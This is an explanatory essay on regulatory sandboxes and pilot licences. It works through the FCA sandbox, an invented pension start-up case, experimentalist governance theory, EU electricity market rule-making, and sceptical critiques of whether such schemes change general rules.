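# Whether regulatory sandboxes and pilot licensing produce durable rule change

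## What sandboxes and pilot licences are, and what counts as lasting change

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test a product or service, usually on real customers, with guidance on the rules, relief from some of them, or both. A pilot licence is a similar tool, a temporary, conditional permission to practise or operate that an authority issues to learn whether a permanent class of licence should exist. Governments use both when the ordinary rules forbid something new or leave its legality unclear. Some of these trials lead to a lasting general rule, while others lapse or leave a handful of firms with a private exemption.

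### Where sandboxes came from

Trying out a law on part of the population is an old practice. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) traces it to seventeenth-century France, where the aim was to fit national policy to local budgets and customs, with little thought of gathering evidence. The word "sandbox" came later, from software. *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products* (Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong) explains that game developers release an unfinished game to players inside a closed space and learn from how they use it.

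Sir Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, brought the idea to finance, modelling it on clinical trials of medicines, according to Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). The Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, whether such a scheme was feasible. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) concluded that it was, and the sandbox opened in June 2016. Over the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

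Other countries quickly copied the scheme. The World Bank (2020) found that about 56 per cent of sandboxes for financial technology dated from 2018 and 2019, and about a fifth from the first half of 2020. By July 2026 the Datasphere Initiative (2026), which maps sandboxes worldwide, had counted 263 in 93 countries, including 90 for AI in 39 countries.

In 2015 the FCA hoped that its sandbox would make it quicker and cheaper to bring products to market, improve access to finance, lead to more new products, and build in consumer safeguards from the start. It did not list changing the rules for everyone among the benefits. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit*, a guide for regulators, defines a sandbox more ambitiously and includes developing a suitable regulatory environment for the innovation in its purpose. A scheme could therefore achieve all the FCA's aims without changing any rules,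 but it would fulfil only part of its purpose under the OECD's definition.

### Five instruments under one name

People use "sandbox" for arrangements that do quite different things in law.

The mildest option is guidance. The regulator tells the firm how it reads the existing rules, without changing them, and a firm that follows the advice can rely on the regulator not to act against it. The FCA also planned "no enforcement action letters", written promises not to punish a firm for a test while it runs. It meant to issue them only where it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke no rule, though Philipsen and colleagues describe the letters as also covering foreseen and unforeseen breaches. Such a letter does not limit the firm's liability to its customers. Some sandboxes offer only guidance. Ranchordás gives the example of a health care sandbox run by France's data protection authority,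 which permits no departure from EU data protection law. Ahern counts the inability to relax legal rules among the reasons developers may stay away from sandboxes under the EU's AI Act.

A waiver goes further by exempting a named participant from a named rule for a set period. British law let the FCA grant one only if complying with the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver would not harm the FCA's own objectives. The FCA also could not waive requirements that came from EU law, which in 2015 covered a good deal of finance. So a regulator may be unable to waive the rules that stand in a firm's way, even for a test.

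Neither tool is enough for a start-up with no licence, since providing financial services without authorisation is a criminal offence in Britain (FCA 2016). Such a firm needs a temporary permit. Under the FCA's version, "restricted authorisation", the firm meets requirements scaled to its test, serves only the agreed number of customers, and applies to have the restrictions lifted when it can meet the full requirements. The FCA came to use this tool more than any other. South Korea also issues temporary permits.

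A pilot licence looks much like a temporary permit, but it tests whether a new kind of practitioner or business should exist, rather than whether a particular firm is fit to trade. If a state licensed forty trained technicians for three years to fit hearing aids, work that the law reserves for audiologists, and then created no permanent class of licence, all forty would lose that occupation the day the pilot ended. This would put pressure on the state to make the licence permanent, which it would not face if a bank abandoned an app it had tested in a sandbox.

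The last type is the experimental statute with an expiry date, in which the legislature replaces the ordinary rules for a limited time or empowers ministers to do so. Such statutes are common in some countries. Ranchordás cites a count of more than 50 Dutch statutes in 2018 that allowed experimental regulations. Philipsen and colleagues sharply distinguish a statutory experiment, which creates new, temporary law with parliament's authority, from a sandbox, which is usually a policy on how to enforce existing law. An agency adopts that policy under general powers that the legislature granted without experiments in mind. An agency acting alone can start a trial sooner, but it may lack the power to make the rule that turns out to be needed.

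### One applicant from start to finish

Tiller is an invented start-up whose software recommends how people should draw on their pension savings. In this example, a rule requires a qualified adviser to approve each recommendation before the customer sees it. Tiller wants to send its recommendations instantly, and it has no authorisation.

Under the FCA's procedure, Tiller first submits a proposal showing that its product is a financial service, that it is new, that it would benefit consumers, that the firm needs a sandbox to test it, and that the firm has studied the rules and the risks. The FCA accepts the proposal, assigns a case officer, and agrees the terms of the test with Tiller. Tiller gets a restricted authorisation and a waiver of the approval rule, covering 300 customers for six months. It must report monthly on complaints and on how often a human adviser disagrees with the software.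 Customers receive their recommendation at once, but are told not to act on it until an adviser has checked it and they have received a second message. The FCA describes a real test that handled recommendations this way. Tiller also writes an exit plan so that it can close the test at any point with little harm to the customers taking part. After the test, Tiller submits a final report, which the FCA reviews.

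The process can end well before that. Nine of the first 50 firms that the FCA accepted never tested, some because they could not secure a partner, and banks refused accounts to a number of others in the programme. A test can also stop midway because the FCA closes it or because customers do not come, which led one firm in the first year to use its exit plan. Or a test can finish with poor results, as when advisers overrule Tiller's software in a fifth of cases and Tiller drops the product.

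Suppose instead that the results are good. Tiller may find that it can operate under the ordinary rule, because an adviser needs ten minutes per case and customers do not mind the wait. The FCA then lifts the restrictions on Tiller's authorisation, the waiver lapses, and nobody has a reason to change the rule. The rule becomes an issue only if the product both works and cannot exist under it. In that case, as the waiver nears its end, the FCA must let it lapse, extend it, or change the rule.

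Tiller has no right to the answer it wants. Philipsen and colleagues advise governments to say in advance that a positive evaluation does not guarantee market access, partly because the agency may lack the power to make the necessary change. The FCA's chart of the process ends with the firm deciding whether to launch, and includes no step where the FCA decides what to do about the rule. French law is stricter with statutory experiments. In 1993 the Constitutional Council required the authorities to follow an evaluation with one of four actions listed by Ranchordás: maintaining the measure, modifying it, extending it to everyone, or abandoning it.

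### A ladder of outcomes

For the rulebook, the possible results of Tiller's test form a ladder.

1. **The firm exits.** Tiller closes, or complies with the ordinary rule. The rule stands as before.
2. **The regulator renews the firm's waiver.** Tiller carries on and its rivals may not follow. France's financial markets regulator has criticised sandboxes for this sort of division, in which established firms bear the full rules, selected newcomers bear lighter ones, and newcomers with comparable services whom the regulator did not select bear the full rules as well.
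3. **The regulator issues guidance.** It publishes a general statement that, say, an adviser's check within 48 hours counts as approval. Any firm can rely on this, though the agency can withdraw it fairly easily.
4. **The regulator amends the regulation.** The approval rule now has different words, after whatever consultation the law demands.
5. **The legislature amends the statute.** This is the only way up if the approval requirement sits in an Act of Parliament.

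Rule adoption extends what a pilot permitted to firms that were never in it. On the ladder, it falls between renewing the waiver and issuing guidance. Above that point, the rungs are ranked by who has to agree to the change and how hard it is to undo. They are not ranked by how many people benefit, and guidance that every adviser in the country relies on may matter more than a clause in an Act that nobody invokes. An outcome at the bottom of the ladder is not always a failure, because a sandbox can show that the suspended rule was protecting people and should be kept.

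Waivers can also lead an agency to amend a rule. *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) describes how this can work. It is a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. The agency grants waivers on condition that each firm meets the rule's purpose by another method. It then compares firms that chose different methods, and over time may gather grounds for amending the rule. The agency would learn much less from a waiver that only Tiller could obtain. Fairness is less of a worry if any firm can apply and the agency advertises the offer widely.

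### Four tests of durability

A rule change is durable if it passes four tests. It is general, so that anyone who meets its conditions can use it, whether or not they took part in the pilot. It has no expiry date. It is still in force after the pilot has closed and the minister, official or firm behind it has moved on. And people use it in practice.

A rule change can be general, permanent and politically secure but still go unused. In a hypothetical case, a transport regulator runs a pilot with delivery robots and then amends its regulations so that any company may operate them on pavements. The amendment has no end date, and two later ministers leave it in place. But it requires a type of insurance that no insurer sells, and six years later no company has registered a robot. Anyone who counted amended regulations would record this as a success.

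In the other, a city lets home cooks sell meals under an ordinance that expires every five years. Any resident who passes a hygiene course qualifies. Councils of two different parties have renewed the ordinance, its original champion has retired, and some 900 cooks depend on it. The ordinance fails only the test of expiry. That failure matters because restaurant owners get a new chance to end the scheme at each renewal, and a cook who wants a bank loan for a bigger kitchen has to explain why the business will still be legal in year six. Even so, most people would prefer this rule to the one about robots.

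The expiry date may also be deliberate. ACUS notes that such a date can help ensure that the public has a say in whether to keep or change a rule. Someone persuaded by this wants to preserve the council's routine of collecting complaints and inspection results, comparing them, and revising the terms, rather than the text of the ordinance. The routine and the text can each last without the other. If the council renews the ordinance every five years without reviewing the evidence, the rule lasts but the council has no habit of revising it.

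Writers on pilots disagree partly because they look for different kinds of lasting change. Experimentalists, who want local units to try their own methods and the rules to change as results come in, care most about making revision a habit. Sceptics and gradualists argue mainly about the rule itself. Sceptics question whether firms outside the pilot ever get one, while gradualists focus on how it survives opposition from people who stood to lose from it. A city that rewrote its home-cooking terms every five years could satisfy an experimentalist, but a sceptic could still ask which terms a cook can rely on.

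### Would the rule have changed anyway?

If the FCA amends the approval rule a year after Tiller's test, the test may not have caused the amendment, even though the order of events suggests it did.

ACUS discusses a related mistake. An agency may credit a safety regulation for a fall in accidents when firms had in fact changed their machinery at about the same time for other reasons. Similarly, when a rule changes after a pilot, the pilot may not have caused the change.

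In the first year of the FCA's sandbox, for example, several firms tested apps that gathered a customer's accounts in one place, and they struggled to get data from the banks. In 2017 the FCA attributed the coming rules and standards for sharing such data to the EU's second Payment Services Directive and to Britain's Open Banking initiative, which was already working with nine banks on common standards. Someone who saw only the sandbox tests and the later rules would wrongly conclude that the tests had led to the rules.

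Selection makes this problem worse. Officials have good reason to run pilots where they already lean towards change, so pilots will tend to cluster around rules that were already weak. Firms also choose whether to take part, and ACUS warns that those who volunteer for a new practice may differ from those a general rule would later cover. The French Council of State's 2019 review of two decades of legal experiments found, in Ranchordás's summary, that authorities had extended measures to everyone before evaluating them and had used some experiments to support decisions already made. She also reports Dutch experiments that became permanent law although their results were clearly negative. In those cases a lasting rule did follow the pilot, but the pilot's findings can hardly have been the reason.

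Counting only rule changes can also understate a pilot's influence. A pilot may persuade a ministry to drop a bad amendment, or produce data that a regulator abroad uses, without changing any domestic rule.

Nobody assigns pilots to rules at random, and Ahern notes how little empirical research exists on the effects of sandboxes of any kind, so the remaining evidence comes from comparing countries and reading regulators' documents. If three neighbouring countries with similar software and no sandbox amended the same rule in the same year, Tiller's test deserves little credit for the change. Documents can give stronger evidence. If the new rule gives advisers 48 hours to check a recommendation, and the FCA's published reasons cite Tiller's finding that customers almost never acted sooner, the choice of 48 hours would be hard to explain without the test. If the 48 hours was already in a draft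 from the year before Tiller applied, the test probably changed nothing.

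## The experimentalist view: pilots change rules through comparison and revision

Tiller's test would give the FCA results from one firm, and the FCA could interpret them as it liked. Experimentalists think that regulators learn more, and find the lessons harder to ignore, when several bodies try different solutions to the same problem and have to explain the differences. They call this way of making rules experimentalist governance.

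Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, set out an early version of this view for the United States. They criticized, among other things, how agencies set safety standards. An agency wants to eliminate a risk, producers answer that this would stop production, and the two sides settle on a list of compulsory precautions. They seldom reopen the deal because it took so much work to reach, so the standard usually stays in force after the conditions it was written for have changed. Dorf and Sabel wanted agencies to update standards continually through benchmarking, the systematic comparison of one body's methods and results with those of others.

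### The four-step cycle

Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, found a similar pattern across EU rule-making, from drug authorisation to maritime safety. It has four steps:

1. The member states and the EU institutions agree on a broad goal, such as "good water status", and on how to measure progress towards it.
2. National ministries or regulators pursue the goal in their own way, and can propose changes to the common rules.
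3. In return for this freedom they report regularly on their results, and their peers compare those results with what other methods achieved.
4. The parties revise the goals, the measures and the rules, bringing in new participants whose views have come to seem indispensable, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose, in the earlier example of hearing-aid technicians, that five states agree that more people should have a working hearing aid, without more cases of ear disease going unnoticed. All five count the aids still in use after a year and the cases of disease that fitters missed. One state lets technicians work alone, another requires an audiologist on the premises, and a third allows an audiologist to supervise by video. After two years, the technicians working alone have missed more disease, while video supervision has done as well as supervision on the premises. The state that requires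 an audiologist on the premises now has to explain why, and the five states amend their common standard to allow video. They may also find that patients go on wearing aids that barely help them, and replace the count of aids in use with a better measure.

Comparison only works if places with different priorities can agree on what to count. Dorf and Sabel thought that they usually could, because few governments disown the purposes they care less about. Officials who see prison mainly as rehabilitation still do not want riots, and those who see it mainly as punishment do not want more reoffending, so both have reason to accept measures that cover order and reoffending. If a comparable neighbour then manages both, a government can no longer tell its citizens that it must give up one aim to achieve the other. Even an inexact comparison is enough if it shows a gap large enough to start an argument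 at home about whether to do things differently.

No rule in this process is final. Sabel and Zeitlin describe consensus as provisional, something people need to make immediate decisions. A rule can be binding and enforceable even though anyone with better evidence can challenge it. It could still pass the four tests of durability, since a general rule with no expiry date may be amended many times and remain in use. But a technician deciding whether to pay for a two-year course would want to know which parts of the standard were likely to change.

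### When people will learn from one another

Sabel and Zeitlin give two conditions for the cycle. Policymakers must recognise that they do not know how to reach their goals, a situation known in the theory as strategic uncertainty. Power must also be spread widely enough that nobody can impose a solution without considering the others.

Uncertainty helps because people who cannot tell whether a proposal will hurt them have less reason to fight it. Dispersed power helps because nobody can skip the discussion. Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021), in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, cite a case in which the formal procedures existed without these conditions. The international financial institutions ran a poverty-reduction programme that formally allowed countries to try their own approaches. But the institutions' officials were convinced they already knew the solution,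 and like-minded finance ministries dominated the work in each country. The officials had little interest in what countries might discover, and the countries, knowing this, took part only as a formality.

Some policy scientists have drawn almost the opposite conclusion about uncertainty. *Policy experimentation* (Huitema, Jordan and colleagues, 2018) reports Davis Bobrow and John Dryzek's view that experiments suit only well-structured, fairly static problems on which people agree how to judge success. The disagreement is partly about the word "experiment". Bobrow and Dryzek meant field experiments that test one measure at a time, whereas Dorf and Sabel say that benchmarking does not produce a protocol others can replicate. But the point about judging success applies to both kinds of experiment. If the five states disagreed about whether missed disease mattered, they could not use their figures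 to decide which standard to adopt.

The condition of uncertainty raises another difficulty for licensing pilots. An audiologist can see without two years of data that cheaper competitors will take some of her customers, so she needs a reason other than uncertainty to negotiate.

### Moving those who prefer the old rule

The experimentalists' answer is a penalty default, an outcome bad enough for all the parties that they would rather negotiate a new rule than let it apply. Sabel and Zeitlin note that the default is often a return to an older way of making law that everyone knows is unworkable. In the EU, according to Rangoni and Zeitlin, the pressure often comes from a court judgment or a threatened decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Either rules out the existing arrangement and leaves governments and firms to find a lawful alternative. Private groups can sometimes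 create similar pressure, for example by organising a consumer boycott.

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes an incumbent's choice. Suppose audiologists earn 100 under the old rule and would earn 85 if they agreed to a licence for technicians. If deadlock leaves the old rule in place, they do best by stalling. Now suppose that, without an agreement by a set date, a court may strike down the restriction and let anyone fit hearing aids, which would cut audiologists' earnings to 60. If they put the chance of this at *p*, they can expect to earn 100 − 40*p* by stalling, so they do better by agreeing once *p* exceeds 37.5 per cent. The threat therefore has to be credible but not certain. It must also worry the technicians, who will wait for the court if they would do better in an open market than under a licence.

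In *Destabilization Rights*, Sabel and Simon (2004) explain how American courts came to apply this kind of pressure to schools, prisons, mental health institutions, police forces and public housing. A destabilisation right is a claim to unsettle a public institution that fails to meet minimum standards and is largely immune to ordinary political correction. The failure to meet standards is often easy to establish. In litigation over Texas prisons, for example, a lawyer for the state's corrections department told the attorney general that conditions were in some respects worse than the plaintiffs alleged. Political correction may fail because a majority ignores a stigmatised minority, or because a small group with a lot at stake prevails over a much larger group whose members each have little at stake.

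In such a case, the court declares that the status quo cannot continue and the parties negotiate a remedy, so the judge does not have to know how to run a prison. The remedy is typically a set of provisional rules, which the parties revise as results come in.

Licensed incumbents resemble the small group with a lot at stake. But Sabel and Simon write about public institutions that fail to meet their obligations, and a licensing board that keeps technicians out may be doing what the statute requires. Most people who would benefit from a new kind of licence therefore have no claim that the board has failed to meet its obligations. When a legislature authorises a pilot, it could create the pressure itself by providing that the old restriction will lapse for everyone unless the regulator adopts a replacement by a given date. Gradualists would rather avoid the confrontation through dual-track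 reform, which leaves incumbents' entitlements in force and lets newcomers operate beside them.

Litigation can also end an experiment. Dorf and Sabel concluded from the long American dispute over compulsory air bags that an experimental regime needs some protection from lawsuits until there has been a chance to show that it works.

Incumbents can also sabotage the comparison. Dorf and Sabel expected poor performers to choose equally poor performers as their peers, favour measures that conceal more than they reveal, or overwhelm outsiders with information. They argued that such tactics would fail in the long run as long as a small group of governments wanted to learn. Those governments could agree on measures among themselves, and the agency could publish the results. Dissatisfied citizens elsewhere would then use the figures against their own governments, which would have to supply their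 own data to show that the comparison was unfair. A government that still refused could lose national funds. The argument depends on somebody in the obstructive state reading the figures and having the means to challenge the government. In the hearing-aid example, that person or group is more likely to be a technicians' association than a patient who has never heard of the cheaper service across the border.

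### Three predictions about pilots

This theory came from studies of governments and public agencies. Applying it to sandboxes and pilot licences yields three testable predictions.

The first is that rules should change more often where several pilots run in parallel and record the same things. After a single successful pilot, an opponent can credit the good results to unusually able staff or easy customers. That explanation is harder to defend when five pilots have tried three methods and the same method has performed best in different places.

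Rules should also change more often where organisers publish the results, including the bad ones. A confidential report may persuade the regulator who reads it, but excluded firms and the public can't use it to press a reluctant regulator to act.

Finally, rules should change more often where deadlock is worse for incumbents than agreement. If good pilot results regularly led to rule changes even when incumbents lost nothing by stalling, pilots would not need penalty defaults. If rules failed to change even when stalling hurt incumbents, the experimentalists would be wrong about what keeps incumbents from agreeing.

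These predictions are hard to test because a minister who has already decided on reform is more likely to pay for several pilots, publish the findings and set a deadline. The rule may then change because of the minister's commitment, and the design of the pilots may have contributed little. The most useful cases would be ones where the design varied for reasons unrelated to that commitment, such as a budget cut that reduced five planned pilots to one.

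### Comparing a sandbox with the cycle

A sandbox run by a single regulator lacks many of these mechanisms, although it looks experimental. The FCA's sandbox is a convenient example because many other countries copied it.

The cycle begins with a shared goal and a way to measure progress towards it. The FCA had goals for its sandbox, such as getting products to market faster, but it did not set a measurable goal for each rule that a test might call into question. In Tiller's case, the rule requiring an adviser's approval presumably exists to stop people from ruining their retirement by following bad advice. An experimentalist would start by deciding how to detect such harm, then apply the same measure to firms using human advisers, software or both.

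Local discretion is the step a sandbox does best, since it lets Tiller try something the ordinary rules forbid. But in Sabel and Zeitlin's account, the units with discretion are mostly public authorities with a recognised role in revising the framework. Tiller can ask for a different rule, as any firm can, but it has no part in the decision.

Each firm reports to the regulator, not to other firms. Tiller sends the FCA monthly figures and a final report, which no other firm reviews. The FCA accepted firms in groups, and several firms in its first year tested similar apps for viewing accounts in one place. But each firm agreed the terms of its own test with the FCA, so grouping similar firms did not by itself make their results comparable. A published summary of lessons from the whole programme helps later applicants, but it does not require anyone to explain why one method did worse than another.

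The FCA's process does not include the last step, revision. The FCA may change a rule afterwards, but the sandbox does not require it to decide whether to.

Power is also distributed differently, because the regulator chooses the firms, sets the terms, reads the reports and can close a test. It can also ignore the results without anyone's agreement. A regulator could address some of these problems by recruiting firms to test a particular rule, setting common measures and promising to publish a decision at the end. Several regulators could also run sandboxes on the same question. The EU's national AI sandboxes come closer to this because they operate under one law.

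The participants' incentives are a further problem. Dorf and Sabel proposed "rolling best-practice rules", under which every producer must, within a grace period, match the safest method in use or find an equivalent. A firm that invents a safer method would want it to become the general standard, because its rivals would then have to pay to catch up. A waiver reverses this incentive. If Tiller's waiver became a general rule, its rivals would gain the same freedom and Tiller would lose its head start, so it might prefer to keep renewing the waiver for itself. A sandbox that relaxes rules therefore cannot count on its successful participants to campaign for extending the change to other firms, although a scheme that tightens rules might.

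### Electricity across European borders

The EU's electricity market is a test of whether the cycle can keep changing rules over a long period. Rangoni and Zeitlin studied the market's development from the late 1990s to 2019, using official documents, industry papers and 25 interviews, to find out whether experimentalism eventually brings about its own end. Once comparison has produced a workable answer, people can see who will win and lose, and officials may simply enforce that answer. The political scientist Burkhard Eberlein concluded in 2010 that experimentalist methods would become less important in this sector for roughly these reasons, though he did not expect them to vanish. Alternatively, each answer might raise a new question, or officials might decide that the field would always be uncertain and set up permanent arrangements for revising its rules.

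The clearest evidence concerns the allocation of limited capacity on power lines between countries as the EU opened national markets to one another. Capacity was usually shared in proportion to requests, given to whoever came first, or reserved under long-term contracts. These methods favoured established companies over new entrants. The Commission, Spain, Britain and the Nordic countries wanted auctions, while Germany, France, Italy and others resisted a change. National regulators, grid operators, generators, traders and large customers debated the issue at the Florence Electricity Forum, an informal body that the Commission convened twice a year. They drew on the experience of auctions being set up on the border between France and Spain. Eventually even the German government and companies agreed to auctions, and an EU regulation made them binding in 2003.

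That left open what kind of auction to use. An explicit auction sells space on the line separately from the electricity, while an implicit auction sells the two together. Most of Europe used explicit auctions, which were simpler and could work across very different national systems. The Commission and the regulators organised voluntary regional trials, and France, Belgium and the Netherlands successfully linked their markets through implicit auctions. Between 2005 and 2007 several organisations came to support implicit auctions, including the European generators' association, which publicly reversed its position.

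Regions that used implicit auctions then had to be joined. Germany favoured a looser system that would calculate electricity flows centrally but let national exchanges set prices. The Nordic countries favoured a single algorithm for both. Germany and Denmark tried the looser system, which twice failed to launch and then produced economically incoherent results. An expert group recommended the single algorithm in 2009, and the EU made it binding in 2015. The EU's agency for energy regulators, ACER, estimates its benefits at about €1 billion a year.

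This is close to what an experimentalist would predict. Different countries tried different methods at the same time, others could see the results, and a failed trial helped to settle the choice. The case also shows that provisional rules can last. Auctions remained after 2003, and debate shifted to narrower questions about how to run them. Each new regulation required monitoring and reporting on how it was working.

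It is less clear that the cycle keeps producing new rules. Eberlein focused on a different problem, the payments owed to grid operators that carry electricity for other countries. The forum reached a broad agreement on these payments, but conflicts over the details delayed it until the Commission proposed legislation. Rangoni and Zeitlin reply that the legislation largely adopted the forum's agreement and also provided for later reviews. Those reviews took place, and in 2013 ACER recommended a new framework, but the Commission had not acted on it by the time Rangoni and Zeitlin published their study. They explain that the payments came to only about €200 million a year, the existing system worked reasonably well, and other problems were more urgent. That is plausible, but a formal review still recommended a change and no new rule followed for years.

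The same weakness affects their evidence about permanent arrangements. Between 2015 and 2017 the European bodies created committees to monitor the sector's detailed technical rules, known as network codes, and to suggest amendments. When the study appeared, nobody had amended a code. ACER's director thought it was too early and wanted to collect enough issues to deal with together. The committees are evidence that officials expected to revise the codes, but there was not yet evidence that they would.

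Zeitlin helped to create the theory he was testing, and he and Rangoni say that other sectors need similar study before anyone can generalise. Unlike a sandbox, the electricity trials involved whole national markets, and the participants had a standing forum in which to argue for a common rule. It is also hard to separate the influence of evidence from that of threats in this case. Eberlein pointed out that the Commission could use competition law to rule out the status quo. German companies may have accepted auctions partly because they doubted that their old privileges would survive.

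### Two objections

The political scientist Tanja Börzel questions how much of EU governance is experimentalist. In *Experimentalist Governance in the EU: The Emperor's New Clothes?* (2012), she emphasised the continuing role of hierarchy. On this view, governments and firms deliberate because they know a higher authority can impose a rule if they fail, a situation political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy. Rangoni and Zeitlin list her among the scholars who would expect experimentalism to struggle on highly political issues with clear winners and losers.

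They answer that a penalty default differs from the shadow of hierarchy, which requires an authority that can take over the job itself. The Commission could make the existing arrangements harder to keep, but it could not run Europe's electricity grid. They add that electricity was full of the conflicts that should have defeated experimentalism, yet the participants kept comparing and revising.

Hierarchy and penalty defaults are sometimes hard to tell apart. A 2019 law allows the Commission to take a binding decision when member states cannot agree on redrawing certain electricity trading zones, and gives ACER a similar power when national regulators cannot agree on the methods for reviewing them. Rangoni and Zeitlin see this as strengthening an experimentalist review, but Börzel's supporters could fairly call it hierarchy. *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European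 Union electricity and telecommunications regulation* (Mathieu and Rangoni, 2019) treats the mixture as a matter of degree. The distinction matters when designing a pilot because a regulator relying on hierarchy needs a workable rule of its own ready to impose, while one relying on a penalty default needs only a believable way to end the old rule.

*Laboratories of Destitution* (2008), by the American welfare law scholar David Super, makes a different criticism of the theory, linking democratic experimentalism to the failure of antipoverty law. The federal welfare reform of 1996 illustrates the problem. It gave states wide discretion over cash assistance, required them to report, and judged them largely by how many recipients were working or preparing for work. A state could lower its target by reducing the number of people on welfare, whether or not those people had escaped poverty, so it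 could do well on the measure while poor families did badly. Comparing results would not have resolved a disagreement between a state that wanted less poverty and one that wanted fewer claimants.

Dorf and Sabel would reply that states should measure several purposes at once, as in their prison example, so that a state could not hide growing hardship behind a shrinking caseload. But somebody would still have to insist on measuring hardship, and poor families have little influence over what states measure. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist governance*, acknowledge that disparities of power are a barrier to change and discuss how experimentalist reforms try to overcome them. One way is through destabilisation rights, which let people whom the majority ignores take a failing institution to court. But the court needs a minimum standard to enforce, and federal law sets no minimum level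 of cash assistance.

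## The sceptical view: sandboxes help the firms inside and leave the rules alone

Sceptics think sandboxes help the participating firms gain advice and investors but change the general rule little. Experimentalists expect a pilot to change the rules when other people can compare its results and somebody has to respond to them. Sceptics doubt that sandboxes often work this way, even when the tests go well.

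Hilary Allen, an American law professor, set out much of the sceptical case in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019). She did not reject sandboxes then, and thought the best argument for one was that regulators could use it to try new ways of coping with financial innovation. She also wanted any American statute creating a sandbox to expire after a set period, so that the legislature would have to review the experience before continuing it. By the time she wrote *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025), ten years of sandboxes for financial technology, or fintech, had not eased her concerns and had sometimes deepened them.

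### What a regulator learns from the firms it chooses

Allen's argument starts from the fact that sandboxes are voluntary, so the regulator hears only from firms that want something from it. Suppose Tiller, the invented pensions start-up, has two rivals. One complies with the rule by building the adviser's approval into its app. The other claims that the rule does not apply because its software gives information, not advice. Neither has any reason to join the sandbox, so the FCA learns nothing about them, although a new rule would affect both.

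This is a problem if the FCA uses Tiller's complaint rate to predict what would happen once every firm could skip the approval. It matters less if the FCA wants to know whether the approval rule blocks useful products, because Tiller is the kind of firm it should hear from on that question.

The regulator then narrows the sample again by choosing among the applicants, often with few established criteria, according to Allen. An agency that wants a trouble-free first year will presumably choose the more careful firms, and their good results will be weak evidence of how careless firms would perform.

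Another concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery or the promise of a job. Officials who get most of their information from an industry may come to share its views, especially when they do not understand the technology well enough to question what they hear. Allen thinks a sandbox makes this more likely, because the agency has picked a particular firm to nurture and is partly responsible for its success. She says the regulator may become a "cheerleader", a word she borrows from Ahern.

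Finally, a regulator may not share what it learns with regulators abroad. In *Sandbox Boundaries* (2019), Allen predicted that countries competing for fintech business would have little reason to help one another understand it. A regulator that wants its own firms to succeed may not want to brief the agency supervising their competitors. The results of the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators that tried to run tests across borders, are consistent with this prediction. Of the 38 firms that applied to its first round, which opened in 2020, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Allen found no second round by 2025. But each applicant had to meet the criteria of every country where it wanted to test, which could explain the low numbers even if the regulators shared everything they learned.

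Allen mainly fears that sandboxes weaken protection for consumers and the financial system, so her argument does not clearly predict that rules will stay the same. A captured regulator might loosen a rule for the whole industry, or it might equally keep renewing favours for the firms it knows, which would suit a firm such as Tiller that wanted to keep its head start. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, call the danger of such favours "regulatory privilege".

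Some evidence about capture comes from firms that dealt with the FCA. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a draft dissertation chapter, draws on interviews with 21 British fintech firms, 15 of which had been in the sandbox, and on questionnaires from 32 firms. Firms reported that the FCA rarely compromised on actual rules and that trying to change them was futile. Several complained that they had to give customers documents on paper, which ruled out testing a fully digital product. This was a habit that suited established firms, not a legal requirement, and the FCA seemed unwilling to challenge it.

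The firms' accounts suggest that start-ups had not captured the FCA, though firms that wanted more leeway may exaggerate how little they got. The same firms found staff in the FCA's innovation unit much more open to new products than its enforcement officers. The staff who run the sandbox may therefore champion start-ups without winning over the people who write and enforce the rules. The rules would then stay the same because the rest of the agency was unconvinced.

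### More money for participants

The best-known measurement of a sandbox's effects comes from *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper on how much capital British fintech firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019. By then the FCA had admitted 118 firms to its sandbox in five groups.

The FCA picks firms that look promising, and investors might have backed them anyway, so comparing participants with ordinary start-ups would be misleading. The economists instead compared firms that had already entered with firms that entered later, since the FCA chose both groups. They also compared participants with firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender. Both methods gave almost the same results. After entry, participants raised about 15 per cent more capital than the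 comparison firms, or roughly $700,000, and their probability of raising capital rose by 50 per cent.

Participants and later entrants had followed similar trends before entry, which makes it less likely that the FCA had simply picked firms that were already improving. The firms may still have differed in ways that the data did not capture. The published version of the study also covered survival and patents. It concluded, in Allen's account, that sandboxes help young fintech firms raise capital and innovate, with the caveat that this did not prove sandboxes good for society overall.

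None of this evidence shows whether sandboxes change rules, and the study's method could hardly have detected such a change. The study measures the difference between participants and non-participants, so a benefit that both received would not appear in the result. If the FCA had learned from a test and rewritten a rule for every firm in 2018, for example, both groups would have found it easier to attract investors. A sandbox that improved the rules for the whole industry could even score worse than one that helped only its own participants.

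The timing of the funding gives the sceptical view some support. The effect on funding was largest in the first two quarters after entry, and four quarters after entry it was small and statistically insignificant. Cornelli and colleagues infer that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. If so, a firm gets much of the benefit early, whether or not the rule ever changes, and firms with similar products that the FCA turned away do not get the certificate.

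### Could advice do the job more cheaply?

Participants also get a case officer who explains the rules. Many regulators offer such advice through an innovation hub, an office that answers firms' questions without relaxing any requirements. Allen argues that much of the learning probably happens there, and that a regulator can learn without loosening its rules.

She cites a 2019 report by the United Nations Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which concluded that regulators could settle most questions that sandbox tests raise without a live test, and might get similar results at lower cost through innovation offices. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated what it would take to develop and run a sandbox.

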